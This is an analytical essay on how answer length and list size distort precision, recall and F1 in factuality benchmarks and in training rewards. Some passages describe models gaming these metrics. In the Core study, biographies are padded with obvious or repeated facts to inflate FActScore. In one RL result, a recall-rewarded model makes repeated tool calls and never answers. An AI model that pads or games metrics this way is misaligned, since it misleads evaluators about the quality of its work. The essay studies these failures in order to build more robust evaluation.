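In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) measured precision and recall for six models. To build an answer key for prose, they searched for documents on the question, split those documents into atomic facts and merged duplicates. A language model can then rate each fact's importance, so that an evaluator can keep only the most important facts or give them more weight. Recall is the share of these reference facts that an answer covers. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved documents support.

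They also report the number of claims divided by the number of reference facts, which directly measures how long each model's answers are relative to the key. The results below are for 200 LongFact prompts, with an average of 7.4 reference facts each, all weighted equally.

| Model | Claims per reference fact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% |
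| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 | 36.5% | 34.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 34.4% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.6 | 35.5% | 37.9% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 35.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% |

(The paper's text gives GPT-4o-mini an F1 of 44.4% and the lowest precision of the six models. Its table has 36.8% and the highest precision. The 44.4% is Gemini's recall.)

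Gemini ranks first of the six on recall and last on precision for the same answers. It made about 60 claims per question, while GPT-4o-mini made about 38. Gemini's 21 or so extra claims came with only 1.8 points more recall, or 0.13 of a reference fact per question, and its F1 was 6 points lower.

Gemini's lower precision does not show that it knows less. On average, Gemini made about 17.1 supported claims per question and GPT-4o-mini about 14.9. If Gemini's first 38 claims were exactly as accurate as GPT-4o-mini's, its remaining claims would be about 11% accurate, and its low precision would come entirely from continuing too long. A drop from 39% to 11% seems steep, so Gemini's early claims were probably somewhat less accurate too. But later claims are often about side details, which the retrieved documents are less likely to cover, so a steep drop is more plausible here than it would be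 with a thorough fact-check.

Other pairs in the table are easier to interpret because their answers were about the same length. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen made 5.2 and 5.3 claims per reference fact, so length can't account for GPT-4o-mini's lead of 2 points in precision and 8 points in recall. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model also beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama on both scores at nearly the same length. These lengths are averages, though, so two models that match overall can still differ on individual questions, for example if one writes much more about famous subjects.

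Jafari and colleagues conclude that longer answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality, and results on their other two sets of questions support this. On biographies, Gemini had the best precision (14.1%) and the best recall (10.9%), and it wrote 3.1 claims per reference fact, close to the highest ratio. On a set of prompts called LongForm, Gemini wrote the most, also 3.1 claims per reference fact. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 2.1 but had better precision (27.7% to Gemini's 24.5%) and slightly better recall (8.5% to 8.3%).

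The 14% precision on biographies is far below the scores above 90% that GPT-4o received on the same 183 people. The models and checkers differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what counts as support. Jafari and colleagues count a claim as wrong unless their retrieved documents support it, and for every model, far more claims were missing from the documents than contradicted by them. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing these six models, but the method penalizes models for including true but obscure details.

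For the same reason, dividing recall by precision doesn't give relative list size in this table. For Gemini it gives 1.6, while the measured ratio is 8.1. The division works only when the same matches count towards both scores, and here a supported claim may match none of the reference facts.

### Two rankings from the same answers

List size can also affect a comparison when the same grader checks every answer against a fixed key. In January 2026, Gupta and colleagues published DeepSearchQA, which has 900 prompts from 17 fields. One prompt is to list every country that had between 1 and 2 million people in 2023, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. Each prompt has either a single answer or a set of answers.

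They rank systems by average F1 and also sort every response into one of four classes. A response can be exactly right, contain everything in the key plus some wrong items, contain some of the key but not all of it, or contain nothing from the key. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and Gemini 3 Pro Preview change places depending on which result we look at. (The third row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other three classes from 100%.)

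| | GPT-5 High | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 59.4% | 56.6% |
| Everything in the key, plus wrong items | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| Some of the key | 14.1% | 20.8% |
| Nothing from the key | 19.9% | 12.8% |
| Average F1 | 73.2% | 76.9% |

GPT-5 leads by 2.9 points on the percentage of responses that are exactly right. Each model's percentage has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.2 points either way, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Gemini leads by 3.6 points on F1.

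Adding the first two rows gives the share of responses that found every correct answer, which was nearly the same for GPT-5 (66.0%) and Gemini (66.5%). So GPT-5 had more exactly right responses because it added wrong items less often when it had found every correct answer.

Gemini's lead on F1 comes from the other third of the questions. A response has an F1 of 1 if it is exactly right and 0 if it contains nothing from the key, so the rest of the average comes from the two classes in between. For GPT-5, those classes contribute $73.2 - 59.4 = 13.8$ points from 20.7% of the responses, which is an average F1 of 0.67 per response. For Gemini, they contribute 20.3 points from 30.7% of the responses, an average of 0.66.

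So Gemini's imperfect lists were no better than GPT-5's, but it had more of them, mostly where GPT-5 had nothing right. The clearest difference between the two systems is how often their responses had nothing right, because the intervals for those rates don't overlap. That difference matters to someone who can use a partial list, but someone who needs a complete list has little reason to choose either.

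We can't tell from these results whether Gemini searched better or just listed more items. A longer list is less likely to be completely wrong. If every item has an independent 30% chance of being correct, a one-item list has nothing right 70% of the time, and a three-item list about 34% of the time. Gemini's greater tendency to add wrong items is consistent with longer lists, but stronger searching could produce the same pattern. Average list sizes, or separate precision and recall, would help decide between the two explanations, but Gupta and colleagues report neither.

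Declining to answer could also matter, because a response that claims no answer exists goes into the same class as a wrong one. A cautious system and a badly mistaken one can therefore have the same share of responses with no correct answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. Counting only correct answers would have made the newer model look more knowledgeable.

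### Over-listing that the extras class misses

Gupta and colleagues count the class with extra items as over-listing, and they give several examples. An agent asked who won the 1994 World Cup answers "Brazil and Italy", naming both finalists. When asked for the capital of Australia, it offers Canberra or Sydney. When asked which US states border Maine, it gives New Hampshire, which is right, and Vermont, which is nearby but doesn't touch Maine.

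The World Cup and Maine answers each contain one right item and one wrong one, but DeepSearchQA scores them differently. The ordinary formula would give both an F1 of 0.67. The Maine answer gets that score because the benchmark treats its question as having a set of answers. The World Cup question has a single answer, and F1 on such questions can only be 1 or 0, so naming both finalists scores 0. Over-listing can therefore earn partial credit only on questions with a set of answers.

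A response has to contain every correct answer to enter the extras class, so the class misses over-listing in responses that omit any correct answer. If the answer key has ten items, a response with all ten and one wrong item enters the extras class with an F1 of 0.95. A response with nine correct items and 20 wrong ones counts as partly correct, although its F1 is 0.46 and most of its items are wrong.

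As a result, a weak system can appear to over-list very little. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest over-listing rate of the ten systems that Gupta and colleagues tested, 1.9%. But it found every correct answer on only 14.7% of the questions, so few of its responses could count as over-listing. Dividing the over-listing rate by the share of responses that include every correct answer corrects for this.

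| System | Responses in the extras class | Responses with everything in the key | Share of those with wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 6.6% | 66.0% | 10% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.9% | 14.7% | 13% |
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 10.3% | 76.4% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9.9% | 66.5% | 15% |
| o3 Deep Research | 11.7% | 56.0% | 21% |

After this correction, the research agent based on OpenAI's o3 stands out instead of Haiku. Its raw rate was only about 1.5 percentage points above that of Google's research agent, well within the margin of error, but it added wrong items to 21% of its complete lists, compared with 13% for Google's. The correction doesn't cover incomplete lists. For those we would need the number of wrong items in every response, which the benchmark's grading model already records as "excessive answers".

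### How current results use these scores

The best systems have improved a great deal since January 2026. Moonshot AI's July 2026 model card for *Kimi K3* reports DeepSearchQA F1 scores of 95.0% for Kimi K3, 94.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. On 900 questions, Kimi K3's 0.8-point lead over Claude Fable 5 is equivalent to about seven perfect answers. *FALCA* (October 2026), a paper on training search agents, also reports F1 for this benchmark.

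Two systems can both have an average F1 of 95% but differ in how often their lists are exactly right. A system scores 95% if it gives exact lists for 95% of the questions and gets nothing right on the other 5%. A system that gives exact lists for only 85% of the questions also scores 95% if its other lists have an average F1 of 0.67, as GPT-5's imperfect ones did. For a user who needs complete lists with no wrong items, the second system fails three times as often.

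Developers may also differ in which text they grade as the list. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, asks the model to put its final answer in marked tags and advises grading only that part, because planning notes and search summaries cause grading errors in both directions. The guide also uses Claude Opus 4.6 to grade every system tested, while Gupta and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such choices could explain a lead of a point or less between two developers' scores.

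OpenRouter (2026), a company that provides access to many AI models, scores the same questions by exact match, with no partial credit. The best result by August was 77.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching. The models in these tests get only excerpts from search results and can't open the pages, so the figure isn't comparable with the developers' F1 scores.

In one of OpenRouter's examples, the same answer scores anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the metric. The question asks which universities appeared in three 2021 rankings, and the correct answer is Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. A model answered Harvard and Yale, with a stated confidence of 55%. That answer gets 0 on OpenRouter's score, 1 on precision, 0.4 on recall and 0.57 on F1. The list was short because the model had never searched specifically for one of the three rankings, and precision alone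 would hide that incomplete search.

How much a model searches can reverse a ranking. OpenRouter tested two models with the same search provider, Parallel, and different limits on the number of rounds.

| Maximum rounds of searching | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| 25 | 73.6% | 77.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads with one round of searching and Claude Opus 5 leads with 25, though the runs covered different numbers of questions and the lead at 25 rounds is within the margin of error. With another provider, Perplexity, Opus also trailed at one round and led at 25. An evaluator who limits searching in effect decides when the agent stops, because an agent can't reliably list what it hasn't had time to find. Testing two systems under one limit shows which is better at that limit, and a company that plans to allow more searching could get the opposite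 order.

WideSearch, the table-filling benchmark used to test SearchOS-V1, has the same issue because it also scores individual items by F1. GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score, 84.0%, in OpenRouter's August 2026 tests. The earlier SearchOS-V1 results are more informative because they give precision and recall separately. Recall was a little lower than precision, so the system's tables had slightly fewer items than the key, which an F1 score alone can't show.

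## What if the answer key is incomplete or items are miscounted?

The comparisons so far assumed the graders' verdicts were correct. But answer keys omit correct answers and graders miscount items, and these mistakes can affect long lists more than short ones.

### When the key omits correct answers

People who build an answer key tend to find the well-known answers first, so the ones they miss are likely to be obscure. A model also tends to give obscure answers late in its list, if at all. When it gives a correct answer that is missing from the key, the grader marks it wrong.

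Suppose the key for Method A's question contains every correct item among its first six candidates but only 60% of the correct items among the last six. On average, the first six include 4.8 correct items and the last six include 1.8, so the grader accepts $4.8 + 0.6 \times 1.8 = 5.88$ items from the full list. Measured precision at 12 items is then 0.49, while true precision is 0.55. At six items, measured and true precision are both 0.80.

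The gaps also shorten the key, which raises recall. If the key includes only 60% of the 3.4 correct answers that Method A never lists, it shrinks from 10 answers to about 7.9.

| Items given | True precision | Measured precision | True recall | Measured recall | True F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
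| 12 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The 6-item and 12-item lists tie on F1 with a complete key, but the incomplete key puts the 6-item list ahead by 0.10 and lowers the best list length from 8 to 6. Even if the key omitted 40% of the correct answers at random, the 6-item list would lead by 0.48 to 0.44, because a shorter key makes a long list look more excessive.

Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that QAMPARI's answer keys are incomplete. Crowd workers confirmed 96.6% of the answers they checked, but this check couldn't find missing answers. To look for those, one of the researchers spent 12 minutes on each of 200 test questions. The search found an average of 3.1 new answers per question and a maximum of 16, though it found none for 30% of the questions. If these questions started with about 13 answers each, the benchmark's average, their keys were missing nearly one in five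 correct answers, and probably more, since 12 minutes isn't enough for a full search.

The researchers then rescored their systems with the longer keys. The table shows the system that pooled answers from up to 200 passages and the one that wrote a single list from 50.

| System | Key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled answers | Original | 27.9% | 49.3% | 30.7% |
| Pooled answers | Extended | 33.1% | 47.1% | 33.2% |
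| Single list | Original | 37.0% | 22.8% | 26.8% |
| Single list | Extended | 42.9% | 25.7% | 30.6% |

Precision rose by 5 to 6 points for both systems, and they ranked the same on F1. Amouyal and colleagues reasonably conclude that the original keys are good enough for ranking these systems. But the results don't support the pattern in the worked example, because the pooling system gives much longer lists and its F1 rose by less than the other system's. One possible reason is that a 12-minute search finds the easier missing answers and leaves out the obscure ones that would help a long list most.

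Closed document collections make this kind of error easier to find. To audit their answer keys, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6.2-Sol the question, a set of documents and the key's label for each one. The model had to read every document, decide whether the label was right, wrong or ambiguous, and quote the text that supported its decision. An audit like this can find documents that the key wrongly omits or wrongly includes. However, the model may misread documents in the same way as the systems it helps to grade.

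### When the fact-checker can't find support

For prose answers, the source used for checking plays a role similar to an answer key. The original FActScore method looks for support on one Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which correctly stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The checker marked this claim wrong because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it, although the film's own page would have confirmed it.

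One study measured how often three automatic checkers make mistakes, using 786 facts from 18 biographies written by three language models. Three students checked each fact with full access to the web, and their majority verdict was the standard for judging the checkers.

| Checker | Where it looks | Agreement with people | Cost per biography | Time per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
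| SAFE | Google results, five searches per fact | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

Zhao and colleagues built a checker called BAFE for their length experiment. It did better than SAFE with fewer searches, partly because search results show only fragments of pages. For example, SAFE rejected the true statement that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations, because its five searches kept returning a line about "50 nominations" for awards of all kinds.

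People don't always agree on the right verdict either. The three students disagreed on 101 of the 786 facts, or about one in eight. Some of these disagreements were over interpretation, such as whether the pharaoh Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt" by defending it from invaders.

A checker's mistakes distort comparisons of length most if they become more common later in the text. That seems likely for a checker limited to one page, since a longer biography of an actor has more room for details about films and colleagues that the page may not cover. BAFE reduces this problem but may not remove it. Its verdicts differed from people's on about 11% of facts, while precision fell by only 4 points between 100-word and 500-word biographies. If BAFE marked true facts as wrong more often near the end of a biography, some of that fall would come from the checker. Comparing its agreement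 with people on early and late facts would show whether this happened.

The source used to check claims can change both a model's score and its ranking. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared an untrained Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by five methods for improving factual accuracy. They scored biographies with VeriScore, which checks each claim against ten web search results, and then checked the same claims against the person's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's precision was 35.1% with the web results and 14.0% with Wikipedia. Two of the trained models scored below the untrained one with the web results but above it with Wikipedia.

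Answer length seems to have affected how often the two sources led to the same verdict. One of the trained models usually replied with a sentence or less, averaging 0.6 claims per biography. The verdicts matched on 84% of its claims, compared with 73% to 76% for the models that averaged 24 to 30 claims. This fits the idea that short answers contain basic facts that any source would cover, though the short answers all came from one unusual model.

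A checker can also misread the evidence it finds. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, using web search results. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The untrained model's biographies averaged 12.0 accepted claims and 15.6 rejected ones. At those error rates, about 17 claims per biography had support, not 12. This is only a rough correction, because the researchers chose the 300 claims to balance the different verdicts. But it shows why a harsh checker can disadvantage a long answer, which usually has more doubtful claims for the checker to reject by mistake.

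### Different names and repeated items

On list questions, a grader may reject a correct item because its wording differs from the key's. El Hamdani and colleagues describe a model that answered "marble" when asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of. Exact matching marked this wrong because the key said "Tuckahoe marble". In their earlier work on legal questions, the F1 score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 7.8% to 60.1% when the grader allowed variations in wording.

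Looser matching can also go wrong by favoring a wrong answer over a correct one. For a question about who owns a Paris Metro station, the reference answer is "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". The wrong answer "Paris" resembles that string more closely than the correct answer "RATP Group" does.

El Hamdani and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by letting models write only standard names. When they limited Llama 3.1 70B to names that fit the kind of fact in question, such as awards, its F1 rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. They conclude that ordinary grading underestimates models' factual knowledge. However, limiting the model to awards also helps it by ruling out every other kind of answer. When the model could choose from 3.6 million names of all kinds, F1 was 35.8%. The gain from standard names alone is therefore probably closer to 3.5 points than to 13.7.

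Matching errors don't necessarily favour short or long lists. If a quarter of the correct items at every position fail to match, then precision, recall and F1 all fall by a quarter. The best length for F1 stays the same, because the next item's chance of being marked correct and the cutoff it must beat fall by the same proportion. But with a fixed penalty of one point per wrong item, an item now needs a true chance of being correct above 0.67 instead of 0.50, so Method A should give five items instead of six. If obscure items have fewer recorded aliases, failed matches will be more common late in the list and will penalize long lists under F1 as well.

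Duplicates can raise or lower precision, depending on how the grader counts them. Suppose Method A gives six items and then repeats the first, which has a 0.95 chance of being correct, under another name. A grader that accepts both names raises precision from 0.80 to 0.82. A grader that allows each key item to match only once, as in ListQA, counts the repeat as an error and lowers precision to 0.69. Removing duplicates before scoring leaves it at 0.80.

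### How many facts are in a sentence?

A *compound item* combines several pieces of information, and its score depends on how the evaluator splits it. "Marie Curie was a German-born physicist" scores 0 out of 1 as a single claim but 1 out of 2 if the evaluator separates her birthplace from her profession. Splitting partly wrong statements more finely can therefore raise precision, because their correct parts earn credit.

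The number of facts counted also affects any score with a target. Suppose a biography has 20 claims, 10 of them supported. Its F1@26 is 20/46, or 0.43. If another evaluator splits every claim into two with the same verdict, the biography has 20 supported claims out of 40, and its F1@26 rises to 0.61, although the text and its precision of 0.50 haven't changed.

Even a single splitting method may not give a stable count. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it extracted bare song titles, which aren't proper claims, and marked them as supported. For Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it gave separate credit for two nearly identical statements that she was a community leader.

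### Inflating a score with easy facts

Repeated and trivial facts are a more serious problem when a model produces many of them. A biography of Joe Biden that says "Biden is a human" ten times would have perfect precision. To test how much this could raise scores, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, trained models to write biographies full of obvious statements or repetitions. Mistral 7B's FActScore was 54.0% for ordinary biographies, 83.0% for obvious ones and 78.0% for repetitive ones. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with obvious statements.

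Easy facts could also hide errors. The researchers made about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies false, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their remedy, Core, chooses which claims to count before the checker sees them. It starts with statements that would be true of nearly anyone in a biography, such as "this person is famous" or "this person breathes". A model then estimates the probability $P_i$ that claim $i$ is true, given those statements, and the claim gets the weight

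$$w_i = -\log P_i$$

With natural logarithms, a claim with a 0.9 probability has a weight of about 0.1, and one with a 0.01 probability has a weight of 4.6. Core then picks the claims with the highest total weight, provided that no chosen claim implies another. It also checks that the claims come from the original text and removes any that the obvious statements already imply.

For example, a splitter might produce three claims about the astronaut Michael Collins: that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. The last claim implies the other two and is the most informative, so Core keeps only that one, and the biography gets credit for one fact instead of three.

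| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |

With Core, ordinary biographies again score well above padded ones, as expected. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in the other subjects they tried, including geography and medicine. Their tests show that Core resists padding, but not that its scores match human judgments of accuracy. Core also depends on models that can recognize when one claim implies another.

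Core may also lower scores for honest text. It often selects a detailed claim over its separate parts, so one wrong detail can make the whole claim count as false. This may help explain why scores for ordinary medical answers dropped from 83.4% to 71.3% with Core. Ordinary biographies scored 48.3% when a more detailed splitter was used before Core, which was little different from their score without it.

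Later work suggests that duplicates have little effect on precision in ordinary text. *DnDScore* (2024) applied Core to claims from several splitting methods and found that scores changed by less than two percent for all but one method, whose scores fell by almost four percent. *TriQua* (2026) counted each repeated fact once in 157 ChatGPT biographies, which brought scores only slightly closer to human annotations. Removing duplicates is therefore most useful against models that have learned to pad their answers with repeated claims.

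Facts that don't answer the question may be a bigger problem. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, about two fifths of the longer biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. These figures probably overstate the problem, because human labellers judged only 55% of the removed claims to be irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues left out such a filter because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied and because earlier filters had removed relevant facts. Both choices could be right for their own data, since a weaker model can produce fewer facts about an obscure person and may add irrelevant ones instead.

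### Measuring recall without a full key

Open questions, such as why the sky is blue, have no full answer key. F1@K uses a target number in place of one, so it can't show what an answer omits.

In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) build an answer key from a *background corpus*, a set of documents they assume contains all the important information for a question. Recall is the share of the corpus's relevant facts that the answer covers. They compare three ways to find those facts.

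- The *entailment* method splits the answer and the documents into atomic facts and removes irrelevant ones. A language model then checks which facts imply others. A document fact counts as covered if something in the answer implies it, and facts that imply each other count once.
- The *question-and-answer* method writes questions about the contents of the answer and the documents. It answers each question from every text separately, then compares the results.
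- The *end-to-end* method gives one language model the question, the answer and the documents, and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

The entailment method takes a lot of compute because it compares facts in pairs. For an answer with 20 facts and documents with 60, it needs $2 \times 20 \times 60 + 60 \times 59 = 5{,}940$ comparisons. It also compares each pair without the surrounding text, which can cause mistakes. The question-and-answer method compares only answers to the same question, and the end-to-end method makes no separate comparisons.

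Dejl and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets of contradictory passages, with answers that reflected known parts of them. An answer that gave only one side of a contradiction should get a lower score than one that covered both. The end-to-end method matched expectations most often, 85% of the time with Llama 4 as the evaluator. The best question-and-answer version reached 81%, and its results varied much less when the researchers changed the evaluating model. When they checked 50 outputs by hand, the lists of covered and missing facts were fully correct for 48% of the entailment outputs, 66% of the question-and-answer outputs and 88% of the end-to-end outputs.

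The simplest method did well, but it sometimes failed on long documents because it didn't recognize the same fact in different words. List questions have the same matching problem. When a method misses a match, it counts a fact as omitted even though the answer contains it.

They then used the two better methods on 500 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Five models, instructed to be comprehensive, used three web documents to answer each question.

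| Model | Recall, question-and-answer method | Recall, end-to-end method |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.66 | 0.73 |

gpt-oss-120b scored highest and Qwen lowest under both methods. But gpt-oss-120b's score differed by 0.12 between the methods, more than its lead over Qwen under either one. Dejl and colleagues think the question-and-answer method gives lower scores because it divides the documents into more facts, including more small details that an answer can omit. Recall scores are therefore comparable only if the same method was used to divide the key into facts.

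A corpus-built key also has the gaps and errors of its documents. If the documents cover only the best-known facts, a short answer can look complete, as it did with Method A's incomplete key. If they contain false information, a model loses credit for leaving it out. Jafari and colleagues also build their reference facts from retrieved documents, and they warn that missing or conflicting evidence can distort recall. Using their importance ratings, they found that models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full set.

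Neither approach makes recall independent of length, so an evaluator still needs to measure precision. Chen and colleagues raise a different objection, that a flat list can't represent the order or grouping of facts. An answer that gave every step of a recipe in the wrong order could still have full precision and recall.

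## What do models learn when these scores are used as training rewards?

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a score called the *reward*, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model moves towards the kind of answer that earns the most reward, whether or not its developers wanted it. Training therefore tests the inclusion rules directly. If longer lists score higher, a model trained on that score should start to give longer lists.

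### Rewarding recall, then F1

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer chemistry questions by calling programs, such as one that looks up a compound's molecular weight. The answer key lists the calls each question needs, 3.15 on average, so an evaluator can grade the model's calls like any other list.

When the reward was recall, the model made 18.3 calls per question, half of them repeats. Recall reached 98.3%, but precision was only 19.7%. In 97% of runs, the model used up its allowance of calls without answering the question, which didn't lower its reward because the reward covered only the calls. When the reward was F1, the model made 3.06 calls per question, with 94.3% precision and 90.0% recall, and every run ended with an answer.

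### A bonus for any correct answer

Small changes to F1 can also move the stopping point. *A²SEARCH* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents on questions that can have several valid answers. For example, one benchmark's answer key lists cholesterol as the substance from which the primary male hormone derives, but androstenedione is also a defensible answer. To find such cases, the researchers had five existing agents attempt 49,938 questions 16 times each, then had four other models check the evidence for any answer that differed from the key. They found extra valid answers for 19% of the questions.

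Their reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if no answer is correct} \\ 1-\alpha+\alpha F_1 & \text{if at least one answer is correct} \end{cases}$$

A lower $\alpha$ gives a larger bonus for getting anything right and a smaller penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a question has one correct answer, the model's best guess has a chance $p_1$ of being correct, and its second guess has a chance $p_2$. Giving both guesses instead of only the best one changes the expected reward by

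$$p_2\left(0.9 - \frac{\alpha}{3}\right) - p_1\,\frac{\alpha}{3}$$

The table shows how likely the second guess must be, relative to the first, for this change to be positive.

| $\alpha$ | Reward for the right answer alone | With one wrong answer | With nine wrong answers | A second guess pays if $p_2/p_1$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
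| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

As expected, a 7-billion-parameter model gave shorter lists when trained with a higher $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the model quickly learned to list many answers so that at least one would match. With 0.4, it settled on an intermediate number, and with 0.8, it gave almost exactly one answer throughout training. Most of the training questions had only one reference answer, which also favoured short lists when wrong answers were heavily penalised.

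Zhang, Niu and colleagues used 0.4 for their final models. These are the numbers of answers the models gave on eight benchmarks, including MuSiQue, whose questions require several searches.

| Model and questions | One answer | Two | Three | More than three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all benchmarks | 75.1% | 15.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 1.51 |
| 7B, MuSiQue only | 52.9% | 25.4% | 14.8% | 6.9% | 2.26 |
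| 3B, all benchmarks | 81.5% | 13.6% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 1.23 |

Some of the model's lists on MuSiQue were very long. Its average of 2.26 answers per response implies that the responses with more than three answers averaged about 11. The model also gave several answers to 47% of MuSiQue's questions, although a rough check by the same researchers found alternative answers for only 20%. That check probably missed some valid answers, but the gap suggests that the model sometimes lists several guesses when a question has only one answer.

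Even so, the model that gave longer lists scored higher. Across four benchmarks that require several steps of reasoning, the 7B A²Search model averaged 48.4% F1 and 51.2% recall. A model trained on the same questions with one reference answer each, and limited to giving one answer, scored 44.4% on both. When that model answered each question three times and the evaluators pooled its answers, it reached 46.0% F1 and 49.8% recall. A²Search did better on both scores with about 1.6 answers per question, so its gain didn't come only from having more chances to be right. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the models also trained with different answer keys.

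### Rewarding precision in prose

Precision is the obvious reward for prose, and it favours short answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that writing one correct fact is much easier than writing 50 without a mistake.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards for training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their *truthfulness* reward works like precision. A small model scores how likely each claim is to be true, and the reward is the average of those scores. Their *checklist* reward works more like recall. An answer earns credit for covering the claims on a checklist and loses credit for contradicting them. To build a checklist, they sampled eight answers from the model before this training and kept the important claims that Wikipedia supported.

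The table gives precision, recall and F1 on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, with a target of 32 facts. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on LongFact.

| Reward | FActScore | Precision | Recall | F1@32 | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | 51.1% | |
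| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 95.0% |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 56.8% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 42.2% | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone raised precision by 29 points and lowered recall by about the same amount. An evaluator who looked only at FActScore would choose this model, even though it had the lowest F1@32 and the judge usually preferred the untrained model's answers. The mixed reward raised both precision and recall.

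After training with the truthfulness reward alone, recall fell on LongWiki but rose from 61.4% to 63.3% on LongFact. All the rewards also included a penalty for very long answers, which may have contributed to the drop on LongWiki.

A simpler remedy is to reward the number of claims as well. Starting from a different version of the model, Li and colleagues trained once with FActScore as the factual reward and once with FActScore plus a term for the number of claims. The extra term raised recall on LongFact from 40.6% to 65.2% and lowered precision from 78.0% to 75.7%. The better-balanced model again scored lower on FActScore, which measures precision, at 53.9% compared with 57.6%.

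### All claims correct, or no credit

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter reward for prose. An answer earned 1 point if every claim was correct and 0 otherwise. Each added claim was another chance to lose the point, so this part of the reward never favoured adding an uncertain claim. To discourage very short answers, they subtracted up to 0.2 points when an answer had little detail.

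That penalty is usually too small to offset the risk. Suppose each claim is independently correct 90% of the time. A one-claim answer with the full penalty has an expected reward of $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.70$, while a detailed answer with ten claims and no penalty has $0.9^{10} = 0.35$. The detailed answer has the higher expected reward only if each claim is more than about 97.5% likely to be correct.

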